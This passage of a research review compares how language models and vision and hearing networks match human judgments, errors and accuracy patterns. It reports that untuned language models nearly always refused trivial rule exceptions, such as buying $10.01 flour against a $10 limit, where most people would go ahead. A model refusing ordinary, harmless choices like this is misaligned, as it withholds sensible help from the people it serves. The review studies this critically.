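| Games over several rounds | 10,050 decisions | Base model, 213 to 22 |
| One-shot games | About 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games | Post-trained model, 4.1 to 1 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28–31 people on each of 1,001 problems | Post-trained model, 2.2 to 1 |

The games over several rounds involved bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two classic games of cooperation and coordination. The base models won the comparison with the post-trained models in all of them. Prompt format doesn't explain this, since the base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models received the same prompt, whether in plain text or in the post-trained model's chat format. These ratios count wins and don't show how large the differences were. Many of the models are also closely related, so the 235 comparisons amount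 to fewer than 235 independent tests.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely people follow normative behavior. In a one-shot game, the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Equilibrium predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.62 in these games, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models'. Over several rounds, people start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves, and the normative answer predicts their choices less well.

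The researchers scored the two kinds of setting differently. In the one-shot games and lotteries, many people faced the same problem, so the researchers correlated the models' predictions with the share of people who chose each option. In the longer games, they correlated the predictions with individual decisions. But the scoring alone can't explain the reversal, because post-trained models also did better in the first round of the longer games, which was scored the same way as later rounds.

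Base models learn to continue a text, so another possible explanation for the first-round result is that they are better at picking up a person's habits from the record of earlier rounds. The first round has no such record. This would also help reconcile the two studies. Binz and colleagues found a loss in every type of experiment, but their transcripts contain each participant's whole session, including all earlier choices. Shapira and colleagues gave the models no such history for one-shot games and lotteries.

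Researchers could separate the explanations by asking both models to predict a person's choices in lottery problems, with and without that person's answers to earlier problems. If the base model predicted better than the post-trained one only when it had the earlier answers, its advantage would come from learning the person's habits, even in a task where people are fairly close to the normative answer.

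These results are only indirect evidence about ground-truth fine-tuning. General post-training mixes correct answers with examples of helpful replies and with human approval, which can favor polite or fair behavior over correct predictions. Reasoning training is probably closest to training on correct answers, and it had the largest average drop in fit to human responses in Psych-201. But the gap between 0.14 and 0.11 is small, and the models differed in other ways too. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same Psych-101 transcripts, one to predict the person's answer and the other to predict the correct answer. It would have to leave out experiments with no correct answer, such as choices that depend on how much risk a person likes.

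### Decisions or explanations as the target

A model can also train on people's explanations of their answers. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested whether this helps a model match people's decisions about when to break a rule. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would buy the flour. Language models without fine-tuning nearly always refused.

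Each of the ten scenarios had six versions that broke the rule to different degrees. In the flour scenario, the price ranged from $10.01 to $25. The 303 participants each saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario, answered yes or no, and explained why. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on individual scenarios, using either the answer alone or the answer followed by the explanation.

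They measured how far each model's refusal rate was from people's, averaged over the versions tested. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Decisions only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Decisions and explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations seem to help GPT-4o a great deal, but the two training sets were not equivalent. OpenAI's system rejected much of the data as possible violations of its usage policies, so the researchers could train on decisions for only four scenarios and on explanations for five. They also used 303 answers per scenario for decisions and only 50 for explanations. The comparison with Gemini was fairer, because they could use all ten scenarios and all 303 answers for both. There, decisions alone worked better, although DosSantos DiSorbo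 and colleagues call explanations critical in their abstract.

The format of the training answers may explain why explanations didn't help Gemini. Each answer began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave the reason, so the model decided before it produced any reasoning. Explanations could improve the decision only by changing the model's weights during training. The answers averaged about 18 words, and if every word counted equally, the decision made up only about a twentieth of the training signal. Putting the explanation first would test whether a model can use people's reasons to make decisions closer to theirs.

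Part of the improvement over the original models may come from how the researchers obtained the answers. They set the temperature of the original GPT-4o and Gemini to zero but sampled from the fine-tuned models at the default temperature. Suppose 40% of people refuse a request and a model gives refusal a probability of 0.6. At temperature zero, the model always refuses, so the gap from people is 60 points. Sampling its answers reduces the gap to 20 points without any training. At temperature zero, the fine-tuned models also tended to refuse either always or never in a given version. They were still much more lenient overall than the original models, so training did have an effect, but the table doesn't show how much of each improvement it caused.

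Even a perfect model would not reach a gap of zero, because only about 50 people saw each version, and the refusal rate in a sample of that size typically differs from the true rate by around five percentage points.

The transfer to other scenarios is more impressive, because a model trained only on the flour problem, for example, also decided more like people about loans or late essays. To check whether the models had just learned to refuse less often, the researchers shuffled the six versions into all 720 possible orders. The models' refusal rates matched people's far better in the true order, so the models had learned to refuse more when people did. This doesn't require much detailed knowledge of human judgment, since it is fairly obvious that $25 is a worse breach of a $10 limit than $10.01.

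Oddly, Gemini came closer to people on new scenarios (a gap of 15.8 points) than on those it had trained on (21.9). The researchers may have averaged the refusal rates of several fine-tuned copies before comparing them with people's, as they did in the shuffling test. If so, errors in opposite directions would cancel, which could make transfer look better than it was for any one copy.

### The same answer every time

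A model can also match more human answers without distinguishing between the questions. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used questions about sharing treasure among four pirates. Each question gives the value of ten items to one pirate. The person or model plays that pirate and decides whether their share is acceptable or whether they would swap with someone else. The data came from 150 people who each answered ten questions.

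Before any fine-tuning on these answers, the models applied stricter standards than people. People accepted 81% of divisions in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share and 39% of those in which removing one item from the other pirate's share would end any envy, and they disagreed with each other about both kinds. GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted 100% of the first kind and 4% of the second.

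The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on 310 answers to other questions. On questions about whether a share was acceptable, when participants could see everyone's items, Phi-4 matched people's answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, but it had gone from mostly answering "No" to answering "Yes" every time.

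People said yes to about 73% of such questions. A model that always says yes would therefore match about 73% of their answers, but κ calculated from the answers would be 0. Han and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on so little data leads a model to imitate the most common answer instead of aligning with human judgments.

However, the answers alone don't show that Phi-4 failed to learn the differences. Han and colleagues' statistical model of the human data puts acceptance above 50% for every type of division in these questions. It ranges from 64% to 99% when people know only their own values for the items, and from 52% to 82% when they also know how the others value the shares. The researchers set up their open models to always give the most probable answer, so a model that had learned these rates perfectly would answer "Yes" to every type. Some individual questions may have had a majority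 for "No", so such a model would answer "Yes" to most questions but probably not all.

Phi-4's probabilities would show what it has learned. If it gives "Yes" about the same probability for every division, it has learned only how often people say yes. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.52, as people's acceptance does, it has learned a good deal about human judgments of fairness that the read-out doesn't show.

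Gemma's problems were more serious. Its accuracy on questions about swapping shares fell by over 40% after fine-tuning. Neither the read-out nor the small test set is likely to explain a drop that large. The training data combined five versions of the task, with only about 240 answers for each, and contained more yes-or-no questions than questions about swaps. Training a separate copy of the model for each type of question would show whether the drop came from mixing the types or from having too few answers to learn from.

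## What a match with human accuracy patterns shows

Phi-4 moved closer to people on one score by answering "Yes" every time, without distinguishing between the questions. A model can move closer to people on any score of behavioral alignment without judging as they do, though this is much harder on some scores than on others. It can match people's average accuracy while having almost nothing else in common with them. Giving each wrong answer as often as people do requires much more similarity, but the model may still reach those answers in a different way.

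### The same average accuracy

People judged 63% of the simulated towers correctly. A program could match that accuracy without looking at any pictures, by taking the correct answers from the simulator and reversing a random 37% of them. Equal average accuracy therefore shows only that neither observer is better at the task overall. It also removes the cap that unequal accuracies place on κ.

### The same accuracy in each condition

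In the tower experiment, people's accuracy varied with height:

| Blocks in the tower | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 62% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 58% | 56% |

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that models trained on correct answers for towers of two to four blocks also did worse on taller ones. They suggest that stability is harder to judge in a taller tower. If so, the decline that people and models share may show only that the pictures got harder.

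Suppose an observer locates a tower's center of mass with a typical error of 3 centimeters. If the center lies 2 centimeters inside the edge of its support, the observer calls the tower stable about 75% of the time. With a margin of half a centimeter, that falls to 57%. The taller towers have smaller offsets and more levels to check, so their margins are probably smaller. Accuracy would then drop both for a person running a mental simulation and for a network measuring pixels.

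Unlike people's accuracy, the models' accuracy could also have declined on taller towers because their training set contained no tower above four blocks. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on towers of five to seven blocks instead, its accuracy improved by a similar amount at every height.

Some details of the human results would be harder to match by accident. People did worse on towers of two blocks than on towers of three or four, which would be odd if difficulty depended only on height. On the pyramids, they improved with size, from 68% with three blocks to 76% with fifteen. A model that reproduced both patterns would be more interesting than one whose accuracy only fell as blocks were added. But each tower height had only 20 pictures. If the share of people who are right has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across pictures, the average for each height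 has a standard error of almost 6 points, and the dip at two blocks could be due to chance in which pictures the researchers selected.

Even if a model's accuracy exactly matched people's at all six heights, we would still know almost nothing about whether it agreed with them on individual towers. The program that reverses correct answers could reverse them 38% of the time for two-block towers, 29% for three-block towers, and so on. Its accuracy would then match people's at every height, but its error consistency with them over all the towers would be about 0.01.

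Many comparisons are less strict than this and check only whether a change in the task affects people and models in the same direction. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such a check can miss by giving 54 open language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and comparing the results with published human data.

In the 2-back task, a participant sees one letter after another and says whether each is the same as the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which repeat a recent letter from the wrong distance. In the Stroop task, the participant names a color while ignoring a word that may name a different color. The models shared both well-known human effects. They said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters, and they made more mistakes when the word and the color conflicted. The sizes were another matter:

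| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: says "match" to an ordinary letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| 2-back: true matches accepted minus lures accepted | 36.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Stroop: correct when word and color agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answers with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

A crude rule such as "say match if the letter appeared recently" would produce the lure effect without comparing positions. It would also accept true matches and lures equally often, as the average model nearly did. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared lure effect doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

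Some of the differences remain in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess of false matches in the 2-back task was 35 points, although the excess interference in the Stroop task shrank to about 4 points and may be zero. However, no people did the text versions of the tasks, and the models had no time limit and could see all the earlier letters, so some of the differences may come from how the tasks were adapted. The researchers also didn't test any closed models.

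How well the models' confidence tracked accuracy depended on how the researchers measured it. They calculated the chance that a correct answer had received higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. It was 71% for people and 57% for the models' stated confidence. When the researchers instead used the models' probabilities for the two answers, it was 76% for the 41 models with enough usable data, so the probabilities contained information that the stated confidence did not.

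A betting task went wrong for a simpler reason. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount, including one that was right 87% of the time and always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so the bets mostly reflected a bias towards a letter.

### The same items right and wrong

If κ stays well above zero within each class and level of difficulty, some property of the individual images must make the same ones hard for people and for the model. The cause may be a limit on what both can see, rather than a shared way of recognizing objects.

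In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text, into a classifier. It had the highest κ with people yet reported on the 2021 benchmark, and they suggested its generative training might be why. The result bears on an old question in vision science about whether the brain recognizes things by generating expectations of what it will see.

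Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture from 224 to 64 pixels across. This acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping the coarse pattern. Without retraining OpenCLIP, which has no generative training, they shrank its input pictures the same way or blurred them.

| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% | 0.96 |
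| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | 0.99 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% | 0.60 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 72% | 0.96 |

Shape bias is measured with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture. A model could therefore score highly by naming the shape in a few pictures, even if its answers for the rest matched neither.

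Shrinking the pictures raised OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's, so Imagen's score is no longer good evidence for generative vision. Blurring also raised κ for almost all the other models. The experiment doesn't show how Imagen would have scored at full resolution, which a complete test would also measure.

Part of OpenCLIP's gain comes from its accuracy falling to people's level, but independent evidence suggests that the blur also captures something about human sight. Psychologists have measured how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths. Wolff and colleagues used such measurements, published in 1979, to build a filter for images that change about as quickly as those in the benchmark. This filter raised κ to 0.365 without being fitted to the benchmark's answers. A filter that they did fit to those answers reached only 0.38, and they had no separate images to test it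 on.

The blur removed the same fine detail that people lose when they see a picture for a fifth of a second. The model's weights didn't change, so its method of recognizing objects hadn't become more human. The loss of detail explains some human errors, but it doesn't explain what happens in the brain afterward.

### The same wrong answers

When a task has thousands of possible wrong answers, two observers will rarely give the same one by chance. A match therefore suggests that both followed a similar rule, or at least rules that produce the same result.

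*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies errors on ARC, a set of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and must build the correct grid for a new case. In one puzzle, the rule is to color every shape blue except the least common, which becomes red. A frequent wrong answer colors the rightmost shape red, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

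The researchers looked for short changes to a correct program that would make it produce a given wrong grid. They found such changes for 49% of the human errors they tried to explain and for 51% to 63% of the errors made by two language models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. For both human and model errors, the changed programs tended to be too simple and often fitted only some of the examples. The most common fault was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

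People and models differed in which puzzles they got wrong. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with each model's at 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, simple classifiers would tell which was which about two times in three. They did little better than chance with the two most accurate setups, but those setups gave them fewer errors to learn from.

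People and models seem to work through the examples differently. When people's rules fitted only some of the examples, they fitted the first one or more in 41% of cases and the last one or more in 17%, as one would expect if people check examples in order and stop early. Only one of the four model setups similarly favoured the first examples.

LeGris and colleagues think both people and models settle for a good-enough rule. That is plausible, and the model they ran at several levels of effort did produce simpler wrong rules when it reasoned less. But almost any solver that runs out of effort before finding a complicated rule will end up with a simple one. Different rules can also produce the same wrong grid. The researchers found a median of two programs per human error they could reproduce.

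### The same spread of answers

The strictest match requires a model to give each answer to each item as often as people do. A model that does this on new items can predict how a population will respond, regardless of how it works internally. On items people have already answered, a table of their recorded answers would match just as well, but it couldn't judge a new tower.

The spread across individuals can also be wrong when the total is right. *Cognitive reflection tests* contain questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, you are now second, but many people say first. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compared people with simulated people, each played by a language model. On one such test, the simulated people played by Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 33.3% of the time, exactly the human rate after an adjustment for familiarity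 with the questions. The same questions were the most and least tempting for real and simulated people.

But half of these agents answered all four questions correctly, so the other half must have given the tempting answer two times in three. If every agent had given it independently one time in three, with no other errors, only about 20% would have scored perfectly. On a second test the model's rate was 25.5%, against 41.1% for people. A trainee teacher would meet a class where some students never give the tempting answer and the rest usually do.

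Fine-tuning on human responses directly rewards a model for matching the spread of people's answers, so a match on similar items is mostly evidence that the training worked. In Hou's tests, the advantage of this training disappeared in a separate experiment. A resemblance that the model wasn't trained to produce is better evidence of where human errors come from.

### Human-like errors from correct answers

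Models trained only on correct answers sometimes make the same kinds of errors as people. The best examples come from hearing. Francl and McDermott (2022) trained a network to locate sounds and tested it on simulated versions of many experiments that others had run on people. According to MIT News, its results repeatedly matched those of people.

People judge direction partly from small differences in when a sound reaches each ear and how loud it is at each. *Models optimized for real-world tasks* describes how networks trained to locate sounds learn to use these two cues at different pitches, as people do. The networks also judge the height of a sound's source from the way the outer ear changes the sound. This happens when the network's input preserves the precise timing of signals from the ear.

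One human error, the precedence effect, comes from a useful strategy. When two clicks come from different places in quick succession, people tend to hear both at the location of the first. Ignoring the location of late sounds helps in ordinary rooms, where echoes arrive slightly late and from misleading directions. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* reports that networks show the effect when trained in rooms with echoes but not when trained without echoes. Training on correct labels taught the networks a strategy that works well in rooms but produces an illusion in the laboratory.

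Other studies of hearing have found similar results. In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) trained networks to estimate pitch from a realistic simulation of the inner ear. The best-performing networks reproduced many features of human judgments. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) found that networks trained to recognize everyday sounds matched people's accuracy patterns in many conditions, and matched them more closely when the training sets were larger. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* reports that networks that learn to estimate a range of possible locations can also reproduce people's confidence.

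The argument depends on giving the network something like human ears and human surroundings. The tower models didn't get the equivalent, because they learned from still pictures of one gray room, while people have spent years watching and handling objects. So although the tower models trained on correct answers only weakly resembled people, that doesn't refute the idea that such training can produce the errors people make.

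Research on depth is less encouraging. People who estimate distances in photographs tend to shorten long distances and lengthen short ones. In Kubota and Fukiage's *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks* (2025), the fitted curve for human estimates was

judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.81

To people, a point 2 meters away looks about 2.6 meters away, and one 8 meters away looks about 6.5. Networks trained on measured depth partly share this tendency to overestimate short distances and underestimate long ones. They may share it without judging depth the way people do, because any estimator that is unsure of a distance can reduce its average error by moving extreme guesses towards typical values.

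In that study of indoor scenes, more accurate networks resembled people more. Later that year, Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, tested 69 networks on indoor and outdoor scenes and found that those with middling accuracy resembled people most. The most accurate networks made errors like each other's but unlike people's. Kubota and Fukiage first corrected every image for overall scale and shift, which removed some of the errors that had grown more human-like with accuracy in the earlier study. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because the earlier study also found the trend in the errors that remained after such corrections.

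The later study also found that a network's resemblance to people on one set of images can carry over poorly to another. Networks' similarity to people on outdoor scenes had a correlation of only 0.28 with their similarity on indoor scenes. Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because human errors were highly consistent within each set.

Judgments of gloss are the clearest evidence against relying on correct answers. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained one kind of network to label surfaces as glossy or matte. They trained another kind only to compress and predict pictures, without labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. The two were almost equally accurate, at 99.4% and 99.3%.

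They then asked people to rate 50 new surfaces. The network trained without labels explained 84% of the variation in the ratings, the labelled one explained 40%, and the surfaces' true reflectance explained 73%. People also tend to see bumpier surfaces as glossier even when the material is identical. The network without labels predicted these errors well (R² = 0.71), while the labelled one did worse than a constant guess (R² = −1.45). The researchers had deliberately picked images on which the networks disagreed, which makes it easier to tell the networks apart but probably exaggerates how badly the labelled one would do on ordinary images. A version of the labelled network trained on continuous reflectance values did better than the original but still missed the typical human errors.

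In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on 3,888 pictures, using either people's average gloss settings or the true reflectance as labels. People agreed closely with each other (one person's settings typically correlated at 0.86 with the average of the others'), but their average settings correlated with the true reflectance at only 0.52.

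A network with a single filter, trained on human labels, predicted people's settings with a correlation of 0.65. No network trained on correct answers did as well. The one that judged reflectance best was trained on about 380,000 extra pictures and correlated with the truth at about 0.9, but with people at less than 0.5. People's own correlation with the truth was 0.52, so if the network's errors were unrelated to theirs, we would expect it to correlate with people at about 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. Its agreement with people may therefore come entirely from both being partly right.

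Feedback may explain why training on correct answers teaches a model human errors in hearing but not in gloss. A person who hears a noise can turn and see where it came from, but nobody tells a child how much light a surface reflects. Storrs and colleagues likewise doubt that people could ever have had the labels a supervised network needs. Judging towers seems closer to hearing, since people learn they were wrong when a tower they built falls.

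### Does predicting behavior test a theory of vision?

Researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from any of these scores. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed an old distinction from psychology between what a system can do and what it does in a particular test. If people succeed at a test and a machine fails, or the reverse, the reason may be that the test suits one better than the other. Fair comparisons should therefore put similar limits on both. Without the blur, for example, Wolff and colleagues' model had access to detail that people never saw, which was part of the reason for its low κ.

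Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) made a broader objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. The best-known benchmarks score models on how well they predict responses to large sets of images that were not designed to test a hypothesis. A model can do well on these because the features it uses happen to correlate with the ones people use. Bowers and colleagues called for experiments that change one feature at a time, and argued that networks explain the results of such experiments poorly. Bowers later criticized Centaur on similar grounds.

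Several researchers replied in the same journal. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks can be used to state many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks doesn't count against the whole approach. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, defended models that take real images as input and a common scheme for evaluating them. Both points are reasonable. A verbal theory that can't predict a person's answer to a given picture is hard to test, and a benchmark can include controlled experiments.

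The evidence from gloss and blurring supports a position between the two sides. Behavior can test a theory of vision, but ordinary pictures are often a weak test because many theories predict the same answers. Imagen's high κ seemed to favor generative vision until someone changed the input given to a rival model. Measuring the original κ more precisely would not have revealed this problem.

We also can't settle every question about mechanism from behavior. Maia-2 and a beginner, for example, may make the same blunder for different reasons. Kubota and Fukiage similarly warn that a network may make the same depth errors as people while using different visual cues.

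### Tests that separate the explanations

The most useful test items are those on which rival explanations predict different answers, as in Storrs and colleagues' experiment. For towers, a researcher could stack three cubes, each one meter wide, with the middle one shifted 40 centimeters to the right of the bottom one. If the top cube is directly above the bottom cube, the upper two cubes' combined center of mass is 20 centimeters to the right of the bottom cube's center, and the tower stands. If the top cube is instead 70 centimeters to the right of the bottom cube, the center of mass is 55 centimeters to the right, past the bottom cube's edge, and the tower falls. A model that had learned to use only the middle cube's overhang would give the same answer for both towers. Moving the top cube in small steps would show where people change their answer, and whether a model trained on their responses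 changes at the same point.

Predictions about manipulations are the strongest evidence when the training data contain nothing like them. Morimoto and colleagues rotated the bright highlights on a surface without changing the surface itself, which usually makes it look less glossy to people. Their single-filter network predicted this effect on average, though it had never trained on such pictures. For 790 of the 3,888 pictures, it predicted more gloss. Showing people those 790 pictures would be a much harder test of the network than confirming the average effect.

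New images can also reverse the order of two models. A three-layer network predicted people's judgments better than the single filter did on Morimoto and colleagues' own pictures. But on 185 photographs of real materials, the single filter separated those that people called glossy from those they called matte with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the three-layer network. The researchers chose each network's cut-off to suit these photographs, so both figures are somewhat inflated, but the three-layer network had clearly learned something specific to the original set.

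A new task can show whether a model has learned how people judge towers or only how they answer one question. People who misjudge a tower because their mental simulation is noisy should make related mistakes when asked which way it will fall, or how many blocks will end up on the floor. A model that has only learned when people say "falls" would not necessarily make those mistakes. The human-trained tower models failed on pyramids, which suggests that they would do poorly on these questions too, but the pyramid question was quite different. Asking which way a tower will fall would be a closer comparison.

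Changing the input can test a proposed cause directly. Removing echoes during training eliminated the precedence effect, and Hou's swapped images were another such change. For towers, the researchers could blur the pictures, hide the upper blocks or show each picture for a fifth of a second, and give people and models the same versions. If blurring made a truth-trained model misjudge the same towers as people who saw them briefly, limited vision would explain those errors well. If people kept making the same mistakes with sharp pictures and unlimited time, the cause would have to be how they judge balance.
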